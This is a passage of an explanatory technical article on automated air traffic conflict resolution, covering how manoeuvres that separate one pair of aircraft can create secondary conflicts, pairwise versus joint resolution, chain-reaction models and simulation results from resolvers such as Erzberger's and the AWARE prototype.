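# Automated conflict resolution that creates new conflicts: how solving one hazard at a time can fail for the whole system

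## Aircraft conflicts and the programs that resolve them

Automated conflict resolution is the use of computer programs to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. When two aircraft are expected to fly too close together, a program called a resolver calculates a change of height, direction or speed for one of them. That aircraft then flies through airspace where it wasn't expected, and sometimes another aircraft is already due there. The same concern applies to power grids, self-driving cars, satellites and machine-learning models, where people and programs also often deal with one fault at a time.

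In *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026) describe a test of a prototype resolver for AWARE, a European project that is building an AI assistant for air traffic controllers. They took flight data from 4 July 2025 and changed the times at which aircraft entered the airspace to create conflicts. One aircraft, with a callsign beginning EWG, was cruising at flight level 370 (roughly 37,000 feet). Another, EZS, was descending from level 390 to level 370. The program predicted that in two minutes they would pass 1.5 nautical miles apart at almost exactly the same height. A climb of 1,000 feet would have taken EWG clear of EZS but into conflict with a third aircraft, AFR, which was cruising at level 380.

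The prototype detected this and discarded the climb. It tried nine manoeuvres in all, some for EWG and some for EZS. Six produced a conflict with AFR, and a seventh left the original conflict in place. The other two both sent EWG directly to a later point on its route. Because the researchers arranged the encounter, it can't be used to estimate how often such encounters happen in ordinary traffic. It does show why the check matters, since a program that looked only at EWG and EZS would have found no conflict left after the climb.

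### Sectors, separation and prediction

Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. En route controllers, who handle aircraft during climb, cruise and descent away from the airport, keep them apart, put them in sequence and arrange their handover to the next sector (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*).

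Separation minima are the smallest distances the rules allow between two aircraft, typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either one is enough, so an aircraft may fly directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will be closer than both minima at the same time. If this happens, it is called a loss of separation. The aircraft are usually still far from colliding even then, and a conflict predicted ten minutes ahead leaves time to resolve it.

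To find conflicts, a program projects each aircraft's path forward and looks for the closest point of approach, the place and moment at which the two aircraft should be nearest to each other. This takes a little care, because 500 feet is only 0.08 nautical miles. On a plain measure of distance, two aircraft 500 feet apart vertically would look far closer than two at the same height 2.5 nautical miles apart, although each pair has half of the required separation. The AWARE prototype therefore rescales height before adding it to horizontal distance:

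S = d + h × (5 / 1,000)

Here d is the horizontal distance in nautical miles and h is the vertical distance in feet. Both pairs in the example score 2.5. EWG and EZS, which were 1.5 nautical miles apart horizontally and about 17 feet apart vertically, scored 1.6.

The look-ahead time is how far into the future the program predicts and checks, which is 15 minutes in the AWARE prototype. A longer look-ahead gives more room to act, but the predictions are less accurate and more of the predicted conflicts are false alarms. In *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* (2006), the former NASA scientist Heinz Erzberger describes a program that detects conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead but, for most traffic, starts to resolve them only when the loss of separation is 8 minutes away or less. The new path must then be free of conflicts for 12 minutes. He noted that requiring a longer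 conflict-free period makes an acceptable path harder to find. A shorter period makes the search easier partly because the program ignores later conflicts, just as a 12-minute check misses a conflict in the thirteenth minute. Any count of the conflicts a resolver encounters therefore depends partly on how far ahead it is set to check.

### The manoeuvres and what they cost

A resolver has four main tools: a change of level, a change of heading, a more direct route and a change of speed.

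A change of level takes effect quickly and causes little delay. Erzberger's program tried level changes first for most traffic, because in simulation this caused less delay than starting with turns. It moved aircraft in steps of 1,000 feet, or at least 2,000 if the other aircraft was climbing or descending. The main drawback is extra fuel use, especially when an aircraft has to stop partway through a climb. The controller also usually has to issue a second instruction later to return the aircraft to its planned level.

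A turn delays an aircraft by lengthening its path. Erzberger gives the delay as approximately t × (1 − cos φ) for an aircraft that turns through an angle φ, holds the new heading for a time t, and rejoins its route much further along. A turn of 30 degrees held for ten minutes therefore adds about 80 seconds. Here too the controller must remember to turn the aircraft back. Kent and colleagues warn that if the radio fails before then, an aircraft on an open-ended heading may leave the sector or fly into another conflict.

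A direct route skips one or more points of the flight plan. It saves distance and needs no second instruction, so the AWARE prototype ranks it high. But it can change where and when the aircraft reaches the next sector. Both surviving solutions for EWG had this drawback, so the controller would first have had to agree them with the controller of a neighbouring sector.

Speed changes disturb an aircraft's path the least but take the longest to work. Erzberger found them increasingly ineffective when the loss of separation was less than 6 minutes away, except in some cases where one aircraft was following another.

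Controllers differ in which of these they prefer. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews some studies in which controllers mostly turned aircraft and others in which they preferred to change flight level.

### Layers of protection

A resolver is one of several safeguards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, groups them into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance (EUROCONTROL, *ACAS Guide*, 2025). Collision avoidance includes one system for controllers and another for pilots, so there are four successive stages.

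In the earliest stage, planning, designers lay out routes that keep streams of traffic apart, and flow managers limit how many aircraft enter a sector at once. Two newer tools would bring some of the work on conflicts forward into this stage, though people would still decide whether to follow their advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing one that would suggest a slight change of path an hour and a half to two hours before a conflict, according to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*. In *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*, Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026) tested the other, which forecasts complicated traffic up to an hour ahead and proposes changes of level, speed or path.

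Separation provision comes next, some minutes before the event, and resolvers work at this stage. Most of them produce advisories, a term that usually means manoeuvres that a program suggests and a person may accept or reject. The AWARE prototype has an advisory mode of this sort and an execution mode, in which the assistant shows the controller a manoeuvre for a set period (30 seconds in the experiments) and carries it out once the controller has accepted it. Erzberger's program was meant to send new paths to the aircraft by data link without asking a controller, which comes close to a command.

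If the conflict is still unresolved about two minutes before the predicted loss of separation, the short-term conflict alert warns the controller. It identifies the aircraft involved but does not normally suggest a manoeuvre.

In the last seconds before a possible collision, the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) takes over, working independently of the ground. Most airliners carry the version called TCAS. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which draws the crew's attention to the other aircraft, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point of approach. A resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, comes 15 to 35 seconds before that point. Despite the name, the FAA expects crews to comply with a resolution advisory at once. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational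 Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments, told them to make sure that pilots follow resolution advisories even if a controller is instructing them otherwise. A regional safety notice from ICAO allows one exception, where compliance would endanger the aircraft.

The layer with the least time to consider other traffic has the most authority, and the layers can interfere with each other. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) reports that in the early years of TCAS, pilots often changed height by about 600 feet where the manual recommended 300, and so intruded on neighbouring levels. The AWARE prototype stops proposing changes of 1,000 or 2,000 feet in the last minute, to avoid contradicting the airborne system.

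### Primary and secondary conflicts

The primary conflict is the one a resolver is meant to remove. A secondary conflict is another conflict that arises in the process of resolving the first or as a result of the resolution. This definition covers two quite different situations, which Erzberger named separately.

Suppose aircraft A and B are in a primary conflict, and a third aircraft, C, is going to cross too close to A further along A's existing route. Erzberger calls the conflict with C a downstream secondary conflict. It existed before the resolver acted, and it would remain if the resolver fixed only the conflict with B. Suppose the resolver then tries turning A to the left and finds a fourth aircraft, D, on the new path. This is a trial resolution secondary conflict, the only one of the two kinds that the manoeuvre causes. EWG's conflict with AFR is of this kind, because it appears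 only if EWG leaves its level.

In dense traffic, an aircraft may well meet a second conflict soon after the first, whether or not it manoeuvres. Counting all of these against the resolver makes it look worse than it is. A clean comparison runs the same traffic with and without the manoeuvre, and attributes to the manoeuvre only the conflicts that appear solely in the run that includes it. Manoeuvres can also remove conflicts they were not meant to resolve, and a fair count has to credit them for those.

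When a resolver finds that a trial path would cause a new conflict, it normally discards the path and tries another, so a log with many secondary conflicts from trial resolutions may only mean that the program checks paths before using them. The harm comes from conflicts that the program fails to detect, or detects and accepts. For example, when Erzberger's program slowed an arriving aircraft and this brought the one behind it too close, the program kept the manoeuvre and treated the new conflict as the next primary conflict to solve. If each solution causes another conflict, the result is a chain reaction.

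### Local and global objectives

A program's local objective is what its designers score it on for its own task, which here is removing the conflict between two particular aircraft. The global objective is the safety of the whole system in which the program acts, which here means keeping every aircraft in the airspace separated from every other. The climb to level 380 met the local objective but not the global one.

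A resolver can work on pairs of aircraft, but it seems important that it test each manoeuvre against the whole sector before anyone flies it. Kent and colleagues warn that a standard manoeuvre may settle a local conflict and create a worse one downstream. Agent Mallard, the planning program they propose, still takes conflicts two aircraft at a time, but it simulates the whole sector again after each change and accepts a plan only if all the aircraft remain separated.

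A "global" check extends only as far as the program's data and look-ahead time. The AWARE prototype checks its solutions against the other aircraft in the sector. If a manoeuvre creates a new conflict more than 10 minutes ahead, the program still treats it as valid but ranks it below manoeuvres without such a conflict. A plan that is safe for one sector may also create a problem for the next controller.

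Three questions need evidence. The first is how the failure arises, and in particular whether manoeuvres that are each safe for one pair of aircraft can be unsafe together. The second is how often resolvers create conflicts rather than find existing ones. The third is whether the failures come from missing context or missing preferences. Context means facts about the situation, such as the other traffic, the wind, and the letters of agreement that set out how control units hand aircraft over to each other. Preferences are about which of several safe solutions a given controller would have picked, and researchers use "conformance" to mean how closely an advisory matches that choice.

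Information about surrounding traffic is easy to confuse with information about a controller's preferences, because controllers will turn down advisories from a program that lacks either. To reject the climb for the right reason, the AWARE prototype needed data showing that AFR was at level 380. Data showing that the controller on duty preferred turns to climbs would have produced the same answer only by luck. If controllers accept more advisories from a program that copies their style, that is useful to know, but it is not yet evidence that the program creates fewer conflicts.

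## Theory: why safe solutions for pairs can be unsafe together

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler case than the encounter between EWG, EZS and AFR. Positions are in nautical miles east and north of a fixed point. Aircraft A starts at (−40, 0) and flies east, and B starts at (0, −40) and flies north. Both are at flight level 370 and cover 8 miles a minute, so they would both reach (0, 0) at minute 5 and be less than 5 miles apart from about minute 4.6 to minute 5.4. A third aircraft, C, starts at (60, 3) and flies west at the same speed, but at flight level 380.

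Suppose a resolver climbs A to level 380 at once. (The change of level can count as instant, because no other aircraft comes near A in the first few minutes.) A now passes 1,000 feet above B, which is enough. But A and C are at the same level, flying towards each other on tracks 3 miles apart. At minute t, A is at (−40 + 8t, 0) and C is at (60 − 8t, 3), so the distance between them is

√((100 − 16t)² + 3²)

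This falls below 5 miles from minute 6.0 to minute 6.5, when 100 − 16t lies between −4 and 4. The aircraft are closest at minute 6.25, when they are 3 miles apart. The conflict didn't exist while A was at level 370, so the climb caused it.

Whether the resolver notices depends on what it checks:

| What the resolver checks | What it finds after the climb | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | A passes 1,000 feet above B | Climb accepted |
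| All traffic to minute 5.5 | C is still 12.4 miles from A | Climb accepted |
| All traffic to minute 8 | C passes 3 miles from A at minute 6.25 | Climb rejected |

There is some reason to stop the check at minute 5.5, since A and B would be clear of each other again by then. The airspace also has room for a safe solution, because level 360 is empty and a descent to it would keep A safe from both other aircraft. A resolver that checked all traffic to minute 8 would reject the climb and could then find the descent.

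### Five mechanisms

The example contains two separate faults, and there are at least three more that would survive if a designer corrected both of them.

The simplest fault is to leave other aircraft out of the check. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) describes right-of-way rules for aircraft that move along a lattice of fixed points and do not exchange messages. The rules always keep two aircraft apart if they start from different points, but they don't guarantee separation once a third is nearby. Writing extra rules for larger groups is impractical because the number of possible configurations grows too quickly. The paper concludes that some higher-level logic has to give each aircraft its own priority.

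A check can include every aircraft and still end too early to catch a later conflict. One remedy is to look further ahead, and Agent Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic. It also tests what would happen if every aircraft flew on for 15 minutes without further instructions, in case the radio failed. This causes more false alarms, which lead the program to reject some safe manoeuvres.

Looking further doesn't help when two resolvers choose the same free space at the same moment. Suppose one program sends A down to level 360 just as another sends an aircraft up to it from level 350. Level 360 was empty when each program checked it, but neither program had the other's plan in its data. *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (2024) describes a related problem among aircraft that avoid each other using only their own sensors. If two of them choose mirror-image manoeuvres at the same time, they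 can end up flying side by side, each blocking the other's way. The paper reports similar blocking with several common types of avoidance program.

Taking turns prevents simultaneous choices, but an early choice can then remove a later one. Suppose C is absent and A can use level 360 or level 380, while an aircraft D, in a separate conflict nearby, is too heavy to climb and can only use 360. If A chooses first and descends, D has no safe level. If A had climbed, both would have been safe. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (Hand, Mao and Feron, 2011) describes a similar case in which one aircraft moves left, another moves right, and a third in the same stream then finds both sides blocked, even though a solution existed at the start.

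In the remaining mechanism, which doesn't require bad timing or missing data, an aircraft can satisfy each constraint separately but not all of them together. Suppose A can fly at level 360, 370 or 380 but can't turn or change speed. B is crossing at 370, C at 380, and now another aircraft, E, at 360.

- B leaves A free to use 360 or 380.
- C leaves A free to use 360 or 370.
- E leaves A free to use 370 or 380.

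Each neighbour on its own leaves two safe levels. Any two neighbours together still leave one. All three leave none, so even a program that checked A's neighbours two at a time would find nothing wrong. The difference is between two statements that sound alike:

For every neighbour, there is a manoeuvre that is safe against it.

There is a manoeuvre that is safe against every neighbour.

The second statement implies the first, but not vice versa, because an aircraft can't fly a different path for each neighbour. A program therefore can't establish safety by collecting a separate safe answer for each pair. The traffic may still have a solution, since B might move instead of A, or A might turn if the rules allowed it.

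### Avoiding one aircraft at a time

Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) showed in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* that pairwise methods can fail even when a joint solution is available. They simulated vehicles that, like fixed-wing drones, move at constant speed and can turn only so fast. For any two vehicles, they calculated in advance every relative position from which one could no longer be sure of avoiding the other. A vehicle outside that set stays safe whatever the other one does, as long as it starts its avoiding turn in time.

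This strong guarantee covers only one opponent. For a group, the work of doing the same calculation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, and it is already impractical for three. One shortcut is for each vehicle to avoid whichever other vehicle is most dangerous to it at that moment. When Chen and colleagues simulated this with three vehicles, vehicles 1 and 3 turned to avoid each other, though either could have done so alone. Meanwhile, vehicles 2 and 3 drew closer and began to avoid each other, which let 1 and 3 drift together again. The vehicles kept switching which vehicle they avoided until they had entered each other's danger zones.

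The solution was a small optimisation that assigns which vehicle avoids which. In each pair, at most one vehicle is responsible for avoiding the other, and no vehicle has to avoid more than one other. With three vehicles, 1 can avoid 2, 2 can avoid 3, and 3 can avoid 1, which covers all three pairs. Chen and colleagues proved that, with suitable priorities, this keeps the group safe indefinitely if it starts from a safe position.

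The counting also explains why the guarantee stops at three vehicles. Four vehicles form six pairs, but only four vehicles can do the avoiding, so if all six pairs are in conflict at once, at least two go uncovered. The joint rule did much better than the shortcut in 200 random trials for each group size from three to eight, but for more than three vehicles that is a simulation result, not a proof. A later paper, *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021), found more general conditions for choosing the priorities, again for three vehicles. The same limit would apply to a learning agent with a pairwise safety filter as its last layer.

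### A simple model of chain reactions

So far the question has been whether a manoeuvre can cause a new conflict. What happens next depends on how often it does. Suppose that resolving a conflict causes k new conflicts on average, and that resolving each of those causes k more. One original conflict then leads to this many in total, including itself:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), if k is less than 1

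With k = 0.1, the total is 1.11, so chain reactions add only about a tenth to the work. With k = 0.5 it is 2, and with k = 0.9 it is 10. The total grows faster as k approaches 1. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, although each resolution is only slightly worse. At k = 1 or above, the average total is infinite, although some chains still end quickly because a resolution happens to cause no new conflict.

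The model makes several strong assumptions. It takes k to be the same for every conflict, however long the chain is and however many aircraft have already moved. It assumes that a resolver acts on every new conflict, and it leaves out the conflicts that manoeuvres remove by accident. It also assumes that aircraft, airspace and time never run out. In a real sector, aircraft leave, and controllers can stop more from entering. A value of k above 1 is therefore a sign that the method no longer contains the problem, not a forecast of infinitely many conflicts.

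Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, derived a version of this model from measurable quantities. They considered traffic at a single level in which every aircraft flies a direct route and resolves its own conflicts. Their formula is

conflicts per flight = L × r / (1 − e × r)

where L is the length of the flight without manoeuvres, r is the number of conflicts per mile, and e is the extra distance that a program searches for conflicts each time it resolves one. The product e × r plays the part of k. (In this model the net increase in conflicts as a share of the original number, which researchers call the domino effect parameter, is k / (1 − k).) Since r rises with the density of traffic, there is a density at which k reaches 1. *CAMDA*, a later method for assessing airspace without central control, defines capacity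 in much the same way, as the density at which chain reactions spread uncontrollably.

For aircraft flying at 550 knots with a look-ahead of 5 minutes and a separation of 2.5 miles, the model gives e as 46.7 miles. Nearly 46 of those miles are the distance an aircraft covers in 5 minutes, and the detour adds less than one. If an aircraft met a conflict every 100 miles, k would be 0.47 and resolution would almost double the number of conflicts. Halving the look-ahead time would reduce e to 23.8 miles and the increase in conflicts to about 30%.

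This seems to favour short look-ahead times, while the three-aircraft example suggests the opposite, because the effect of look-ahead depends on how the resolver works. The resolver that Sunil and colleagues modelled finds a small change of velocity that clears the current conflict, then deals with any new conflicts the look-ahead reveals. With a shorter look-ahead, it finds fewer of them. A resolver that tests a path before choosing it can use the same information to avoid creating the new conflicts. It seems unwise to compare values of k between programs without knowing which method each one uses.

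Sunil and colleagues also tested their assumptions by simulation. The weakest was that aircraft meet conflicts at the same rate per mile whether or not any aircraft are manoeuvring. This held in light traffic, but when they doubled the separation to 5 miles, resolutions spread the dense traffic out and pushed some aircraft out of the simulated area, where the program deleted them. The model's estimate of capacity was almost 53% below the one fitted to the simulations. Part of that gap arose because the deletions made chain reactions look milder than they were.

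### When simple rules stay stable

The chain model uses k as an input and doesn't show whether a well-chosen rule could prevent chains altogether. A series of mathematical results shows that a very simple rule can do so for two crossing streams of traffic. The fullest account is Mao's (2001) master's thesis, *Driving Parameters for Distributed and Centralized Air Transportation Architectures*, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology submitted to NASA as a project report.

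Mao imagined two endless streams of aircraft at the same level and speed, one flying east and the other south. Within each stream, aircraft are at least the required separation apart. Each aircraft shifts sideways once, when it enters a circular zone around the crossing. It picks the smallest shift that avoids a conflict with every aircraft that has already shifted, and ignores those that haven't. Mao called the traffic stable if this rule resolves every conflict and the shifts never exceed some fixed limit, however many aircraft arrive.

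For streams that cross at right angles, the traffic is stable and the limit is √2 × d, or 7.1 miles when d is 5. The proof depends on aircraft in one stream being able to share the space that the other stream avoids. Seen from the southbound stream, each eastbound aircraft sweeps out a diagonal strip that southbound aircraft must stay clear of. A second eastbound aircraft that moves into the same strip is safe, because the southbound aircraft have already avoided that strip.

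Now suppose that some eastbound aircraft had no safe shift within the limit. Then no earlier eastbound aircraft would be close enough to shield it, and some southbound aircraft would be blocking even the furthest permitted position. That southbound aircraft must have made a large shift to get there. But with no eastbound aircraft in that area, it had no need to shift so far, and the rule requires the smallest shift available. This is a contradiction, so a safe shift must exist.

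No smaller limit holds for this rule, because when one aircraft from each stream arrives at the same time, the first to decide stays on course and the second has to move exactly √2 × d. Typical shifts are smaller. In a simulation of 500 aircraft spaced 5 to 15 miles apart, Mao found a largest shift of 7.1 miles and an average of 2.7 miles. If aircraft resolve conflicts 20 minutes ahead, a 7.1-mile shift requires a turn of only about 2.5 degrees.

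For streams that cross at another angle θ, the limit becomes

d / |sin(θ / 2)|

This gives 5.2 miles at 150 degrees, when the streams are almost head-on, and 19.3 miles at 30 degrees, when they are nearly parallel. *Stability and performance of intersecting aircraft flows under decentralized conflict avoidance rules* (Mao, Feron and Bilimoria, 2001) also covers arbitrary angles.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Aircraft cannot jump sideways, so Mao, Dugail and colleagues (2005) modelled instantaneous heading changes instead in *Stability of intersecting aircraft flows using heading-change maneuvers for conflict avoidance*, and derived conditions sufficient to rule out a domino effect. Hand and colleagues let aircraft enter anywhere across a band extending L₀ on either side of the centre line. The traffic remains stable, but the limits are no longer symmetrical. Aircraft can end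 up as far as L₀ + √2 × d from the centre line on one side and 3L₀ + √2 × d on the other. For a band 10 miles wide, that is 12 and 22 miles. The worst case they constructed requires all 33 aircraft in each stream to enter at the extreme edge, so it should almost never happen. The result still requires aircraft in the same stream to keep their distance from each other, since otherwise an aircraft can be blocked on both sides.

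Dallal's 2017 dissertation, *Safety and Convergence Analysis of Intersecting Aircraft Flows under Decentralized Collision Avoidance*, examines a collaborative rule for two streams of aircraft that also handles conflicts caused by earlier resolutions. It proves that the traffic settles into conflict-free paths within a bounded time. Traffic can therefore be stable even if resolutions create some new conflicts, as long as those conflicts die out.

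The rule can fail when a third stream is added. Mao simulated three streams at 120 degrees to each other, with 10 miles between aircraft. The total flow was lower than in the densest two-stream case, yet the largest shift among the first 240 aircraft was 34.6 miles, and the shifts followed no apparent pattern. With 5 miles between aircraft, the shifts grew steadily with each new arrival, without limit. One aircraft can shield another from traffic coming from one direction, but usually not from two directions at once, so the rule keeps passing the problem to the next aircraft to arrive. Because each aircraft still moves only once, the failure would show up in the distances moved but not in the number of manoeuvres.

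One way around this is to move whole streams of traffic sideways so that only two cross at a time, as Treleaven and Mao (2008) proposed in *Conflict Resolution and Traffic Complexity of Multiple Intersecting Flows of Aircraft*. This replaces one hard problem with several two-stream problems, which the proof covers. More generally, Devasia, Iamratanakul and colleagues (2011), in *Decoupled Conflict-Resolution Procedures for Decentralized Air Traffic Control*, identified necessary and sufficient conditions for local procedures to work independently, so that solving each local conflict guarantees that all of them are solved. They also showed that procedures meeting these conditions exist for en route traffic.

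These results are encouraging for orderly traffic, but they don't transfer directly to an ordinary sector. Mao's proof assumes that each aircraft has information on where all the earlier ones are going and that every aircraft follows the rule. The thesis doesn't address robustness, including what happens if one aircraft doesn't behave as expected. It also omits climbs and descents, which caused the problem in the three-aircraft example.

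### Solving for every aircraft at once

The alternative to taking turns is to choose all the manoeuvres together. Mao wrote this as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation in which some variables can take any value and others can only be 0 or 1. The sideways shifts can take any value, while a 0-or-1 variable for each pair of aircraft from different streams represents the side on which they pass each other. The program minimises the largest shift any aircraft has to make while keeping every pair separated.

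For two streams with 82 aircraft in total, this reduced the largest shift only from 7.1 miles to 6.1, which suggests that the simple rule is nearly good enough there. For three streams with 5 miles between aircraft, the largest shift among 60 aircraft fell from 60.7 miles to 23.1. Mao had to stop at 20 aircraft per stream because of the limits of the computer, so the calculation doesn't show what happens in an endless stream. For that, Mao used a separate geometrical argument, dividing the airspace into suitable strips to show that a central planner could always keep the sideways shifts to about 11.5 miles if aircraft could also move forwards or backwards along their track. Without central planning, the largest shift with this extra freedom of movement was 30.4 miles in a test with 105 aircraft.

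Joint optimisation deals with two of the five mechanisms. It prevents separate resolvers from using the same space, and it doesn't let an early decision stand if a later aircraft needs that space more. It can also show that no combination of the permitted manoeuvres works, which a sequential method usually can't. It doesn't help with aircraft missing from the data or a look-ahead that is too short. For example, a program that looks ahead only to minute 5.5 can find the best plan for that period and still send A into C.

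Solving all the pairs together can take a lot of computation. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, and if each pair has two ways of passing, there are about 35 trillion combinations. Mao's 60 aircraft in three streams had 1,200 of these two-way choices. Good software rules out most combinations without examining them, but running times can still rise steeply. *Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Model for Collision Avoidance Planning in Commercial Aircraft Formations* (2024) reports running times of 30 minutes for two aircraft, several hours for three, and one or two days for five or more, on a high-performance computing cluster. That model traces the motion in steps of about a second, and longer steps could miss a fast crossing between steps.

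Those times are far too long for a conflict a few minutes away, but not every joint method is that slow. The optimisation by Chen and colleagues decides only which vehicle avoids which, and leaves the steering to rules calculated beforehand. A complete simulation with eight vehicles took 25.5 seconds on a laptop, compared with 22.9 for the uncoordinated shortcut. Computing time depends heavily on how much of the problem the program solves jointly.

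Simplifying the problem saves time but can make the answer less useful. Gharibi and Clarke (2025), in *Cluster & Disperse*, criticize many mixed-integer models for imposing rigid assumptions, such as identical speeds or a single change of heading. One of several compromises they review groups aircraft that conflict with each other, solves each group separately, and merges groups whenever a solution in one creates a conflict with another. Another fixes the headings one aircraft at a time in a random order, and starts again with a new order if it gets stuck. Reordering directly addresses the problem of early choices blocking later ones, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees success.

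Agent Mallard resolves conflicts one at a time and can undo earlier changes. It starts with the earliest conflict and tries the highest-ranked manoeuvre for that type of encounter. If the new simulation still shows conflicts, it moves on to the earliest of those. When it reaches a dead end, it undoes the latest change and tries the next manoeuvre on the list. It accepts the first complete plan it finds, which may not be the best. If every first choice works, the computation grows in proportion to the number of conflicts. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the number of successive changes, so Kent and colleagues limited these to three in their design.

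The program counts every resolution towards that limit, including those of unrelated conflicts, so four separate conflicts within the hour would normally exceed it even if none of the solutions interfered with each other. The program would then fall back on a cautious separation by height. Kent and colleagues say that the limit can be raised as far as necessary, but that this makes the search longer. To stop the program from looping, they also forbid it to reverse a turn or a change of level until the conflict that prompted it has passed. This makes the search settle sooner but rules out some plans that might have worked.

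## Traffic simulations: how often a resolution creates another conflict

Theory shows that a manoeuvre can cause a new conflict, but not how often this happens in busy traffic. Most figures on frequency come from simulations, in which researchers can run the same flights with different resolvers or with none. The figures are hard to compare because some studies count the conflicts that a program found and avoided while testing manoeuvres, while others count conflicts that would arise after an aircraft had changed its path.

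### The generate-and-check loop

Erzberger's program starts from a pair of aircraft in conflict, with their flight plans, positions, heights and speeds, and the time left before they lose separation. It then works through five steps:

1. It classifies the conflict. The main list has 12 types, such as two aircraft cruising on crossing paths, or a climbing aircraft that meets a cruising one.
2. It ranks the manoeuvres that suit that type, and decides which aircraft should try each one first. Manoeuvres that cause less delay and stay closer to the flight plan generally come first.
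3. It builds a complete path for the manoeuvre at the top of the list, using models of the aircraft's performance and the wind. If the aircraft can't fly the path, for example because the new level is above its ceiling, the program moves on to the next manoeuvre.
4. It compares the path with those of all the other aircraft in the airspace. This shows whether the manoeuvre leads to a secondary conflict. It also shows whether the primary conflict has really gone, which isn't certain, because the program works out the manoeuvre with simplified formulas before it builds the full path.
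5. It accepts the path if there is no conflict. Otherwise it goes back to step 3 with the next manoeuvre.

For two aircraft cruising on crossing paths, the list can contain 86 manoeuvres: 10 changes of level, 64 turns and 12 changes of speed. The program usually has to try fewer than five, unless both aircraft are arriving at the same airport. If a climb of 1,000 feet would cause a conflict with another aircraft on the way up, a climb of 2,000 feet would too, so the program can skip the higher climbs and go straight to descents.

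Most of the turns are path stretches, in which the aircraft leaves its route at an angle, flies to a temporary waypoint and then turns back to rejoin the route. For any given delay, there are many places to put the waypoint. Together they form an ellipse, because the two legs of the detour always add up to the same length. If the direct distance between leaving and rejoining the route is R, and the detour adds δ, an aircraft that leaves at an angle ψ flies this far before it turns back:

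δ × (R + δ/2) / (δ + R × (1 − cos ψ))

Suppose R is 150 miles and the aircraft flies at 300 knots, so that a delay of one minute adds 5 miles. It can turn 15 degrees and fly 75 miles before turning back, or turn 60 degrees and fly less than 10. Both turns add about a minute, but they take the aircraft through different airspace, so if one meets a third aircraft, the other may not. The program can try four angles on each side of the route at four levels of delay, which gives 32 possible turns for each aircraft.

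Erzberger chose the 8-minute starting point because earlier studies had found predictions accurate enough by then. Both this starting point and the 12-minute check in step 4 can extend to 20 minutes for two aircraft heading for the same arrival fix, where they enter the airspace around the airport.

If nothing on the list works, the program waits until the loss of separation is about 2 minutes closer and tries again. It repeats this until the loss is between 1 and 2 minutes away, then makes a last attempt in which the new path has to be free of conflicts for only 5 minutes. This makes a solution easier to find, but the program may accept a path with a conflict in the sixth minute. That seems reasonable when the alternative is a loss of separation within 2 minutes.

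If the last attempt also fails, the conflict passes to a separate program called TSAFE. According to *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, TSAFE takes control automatically once the time to loss of separation falls below a critical threshold.

### A day of traffic over Cleveland

Erzberger tested the program in ACES, a NASA simulator, using the flights of 21 April 2005 in Cleveland Center's airspace, reputedly among the busiest and most complex in the United States. Two heavier traffic levels included added copies of those flights with different departure times. In the results, an arrival conflict is one between two aircraft less than 20 minutes from the same arrival fix.

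| | 7,000 flights | 17,800 flights | 26,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 830 | 3,574 | 5,963 |
| Arrival conflicts resolved | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Other conflicts resolved | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average delay, arrival conflicts | 76 seconds | 86 seconds | 113 seconds |
| Average delay, other conflicts | 22 seconds | 25 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Paths rejected for a secondary conflict, per arrival conflict | 3.5 | 8 | 6.2 |
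| Paths rejected for a secondary conflict, per other conflict | 0.8 | 2 | 2.1 |

The unresolved cases were all arrival conflicts. Erzberger had limited the delay a manoeuvre could cause to 5 minutes, and the simulation did not regulate how many aircraft reached a fix at once. Some fixes received more traffic than they could handle, so no manoeuvre within the limit could have worked. Erzberger examined these failures and attributed them to the limit rather than the method. In practice, controllers would have to hold some aircraft back before they reached the fix.

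The number of rejected paths is these results' closest measure of the rate of secondary conflicts. In ordinary traffic, the program rejected 0.8 paths per non-arrival conflict. A single difficult conflict could account for many rejections, so this figure doesn't mean that 80% of those conflicts had a manoeuvre that would have caused another one. Some of the secondary conflicts may also have been downstream conflicts, which the manoeuvre didn't cause. Even so, a resolver that tested only the original pair would probably have accepted many of these paths.

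Secondary conflicts also changed which manoeuvres the program used. Changes of level fell from 58% of solutions in ordinary traffic to 48% in the heaviest, because more conflicts had no usable level left, while turns rose from 25% to 31%. The average delay for non-arrival conflicts rose by only 9 seconds, so aircraft still had free airspace to turn into.

The results don't show how many of the detected conflicts resulted from earlier manoeuvres. With 3.7 times as much traffic, there were 7.2 times as many conflicts. The rule of thumb that conflicts increase with the square of the traffic would have predicted nearly 14 times as many. Erzberger suggests that the airways and the division of traffic into levels kept the number down. But the published results include no run with the resolver switched off, so resolution could have increased the total, reduced it or barely changed it.

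### Nine manoeuvres for one conflict

The AWARE prototype uses much the same loop. Pérez-Castán and colleagues published the outcome of every trial for the encounter in the first section, in which EWG is at level 370, AFR is at 380 and EZS is descending from 390 to 370.

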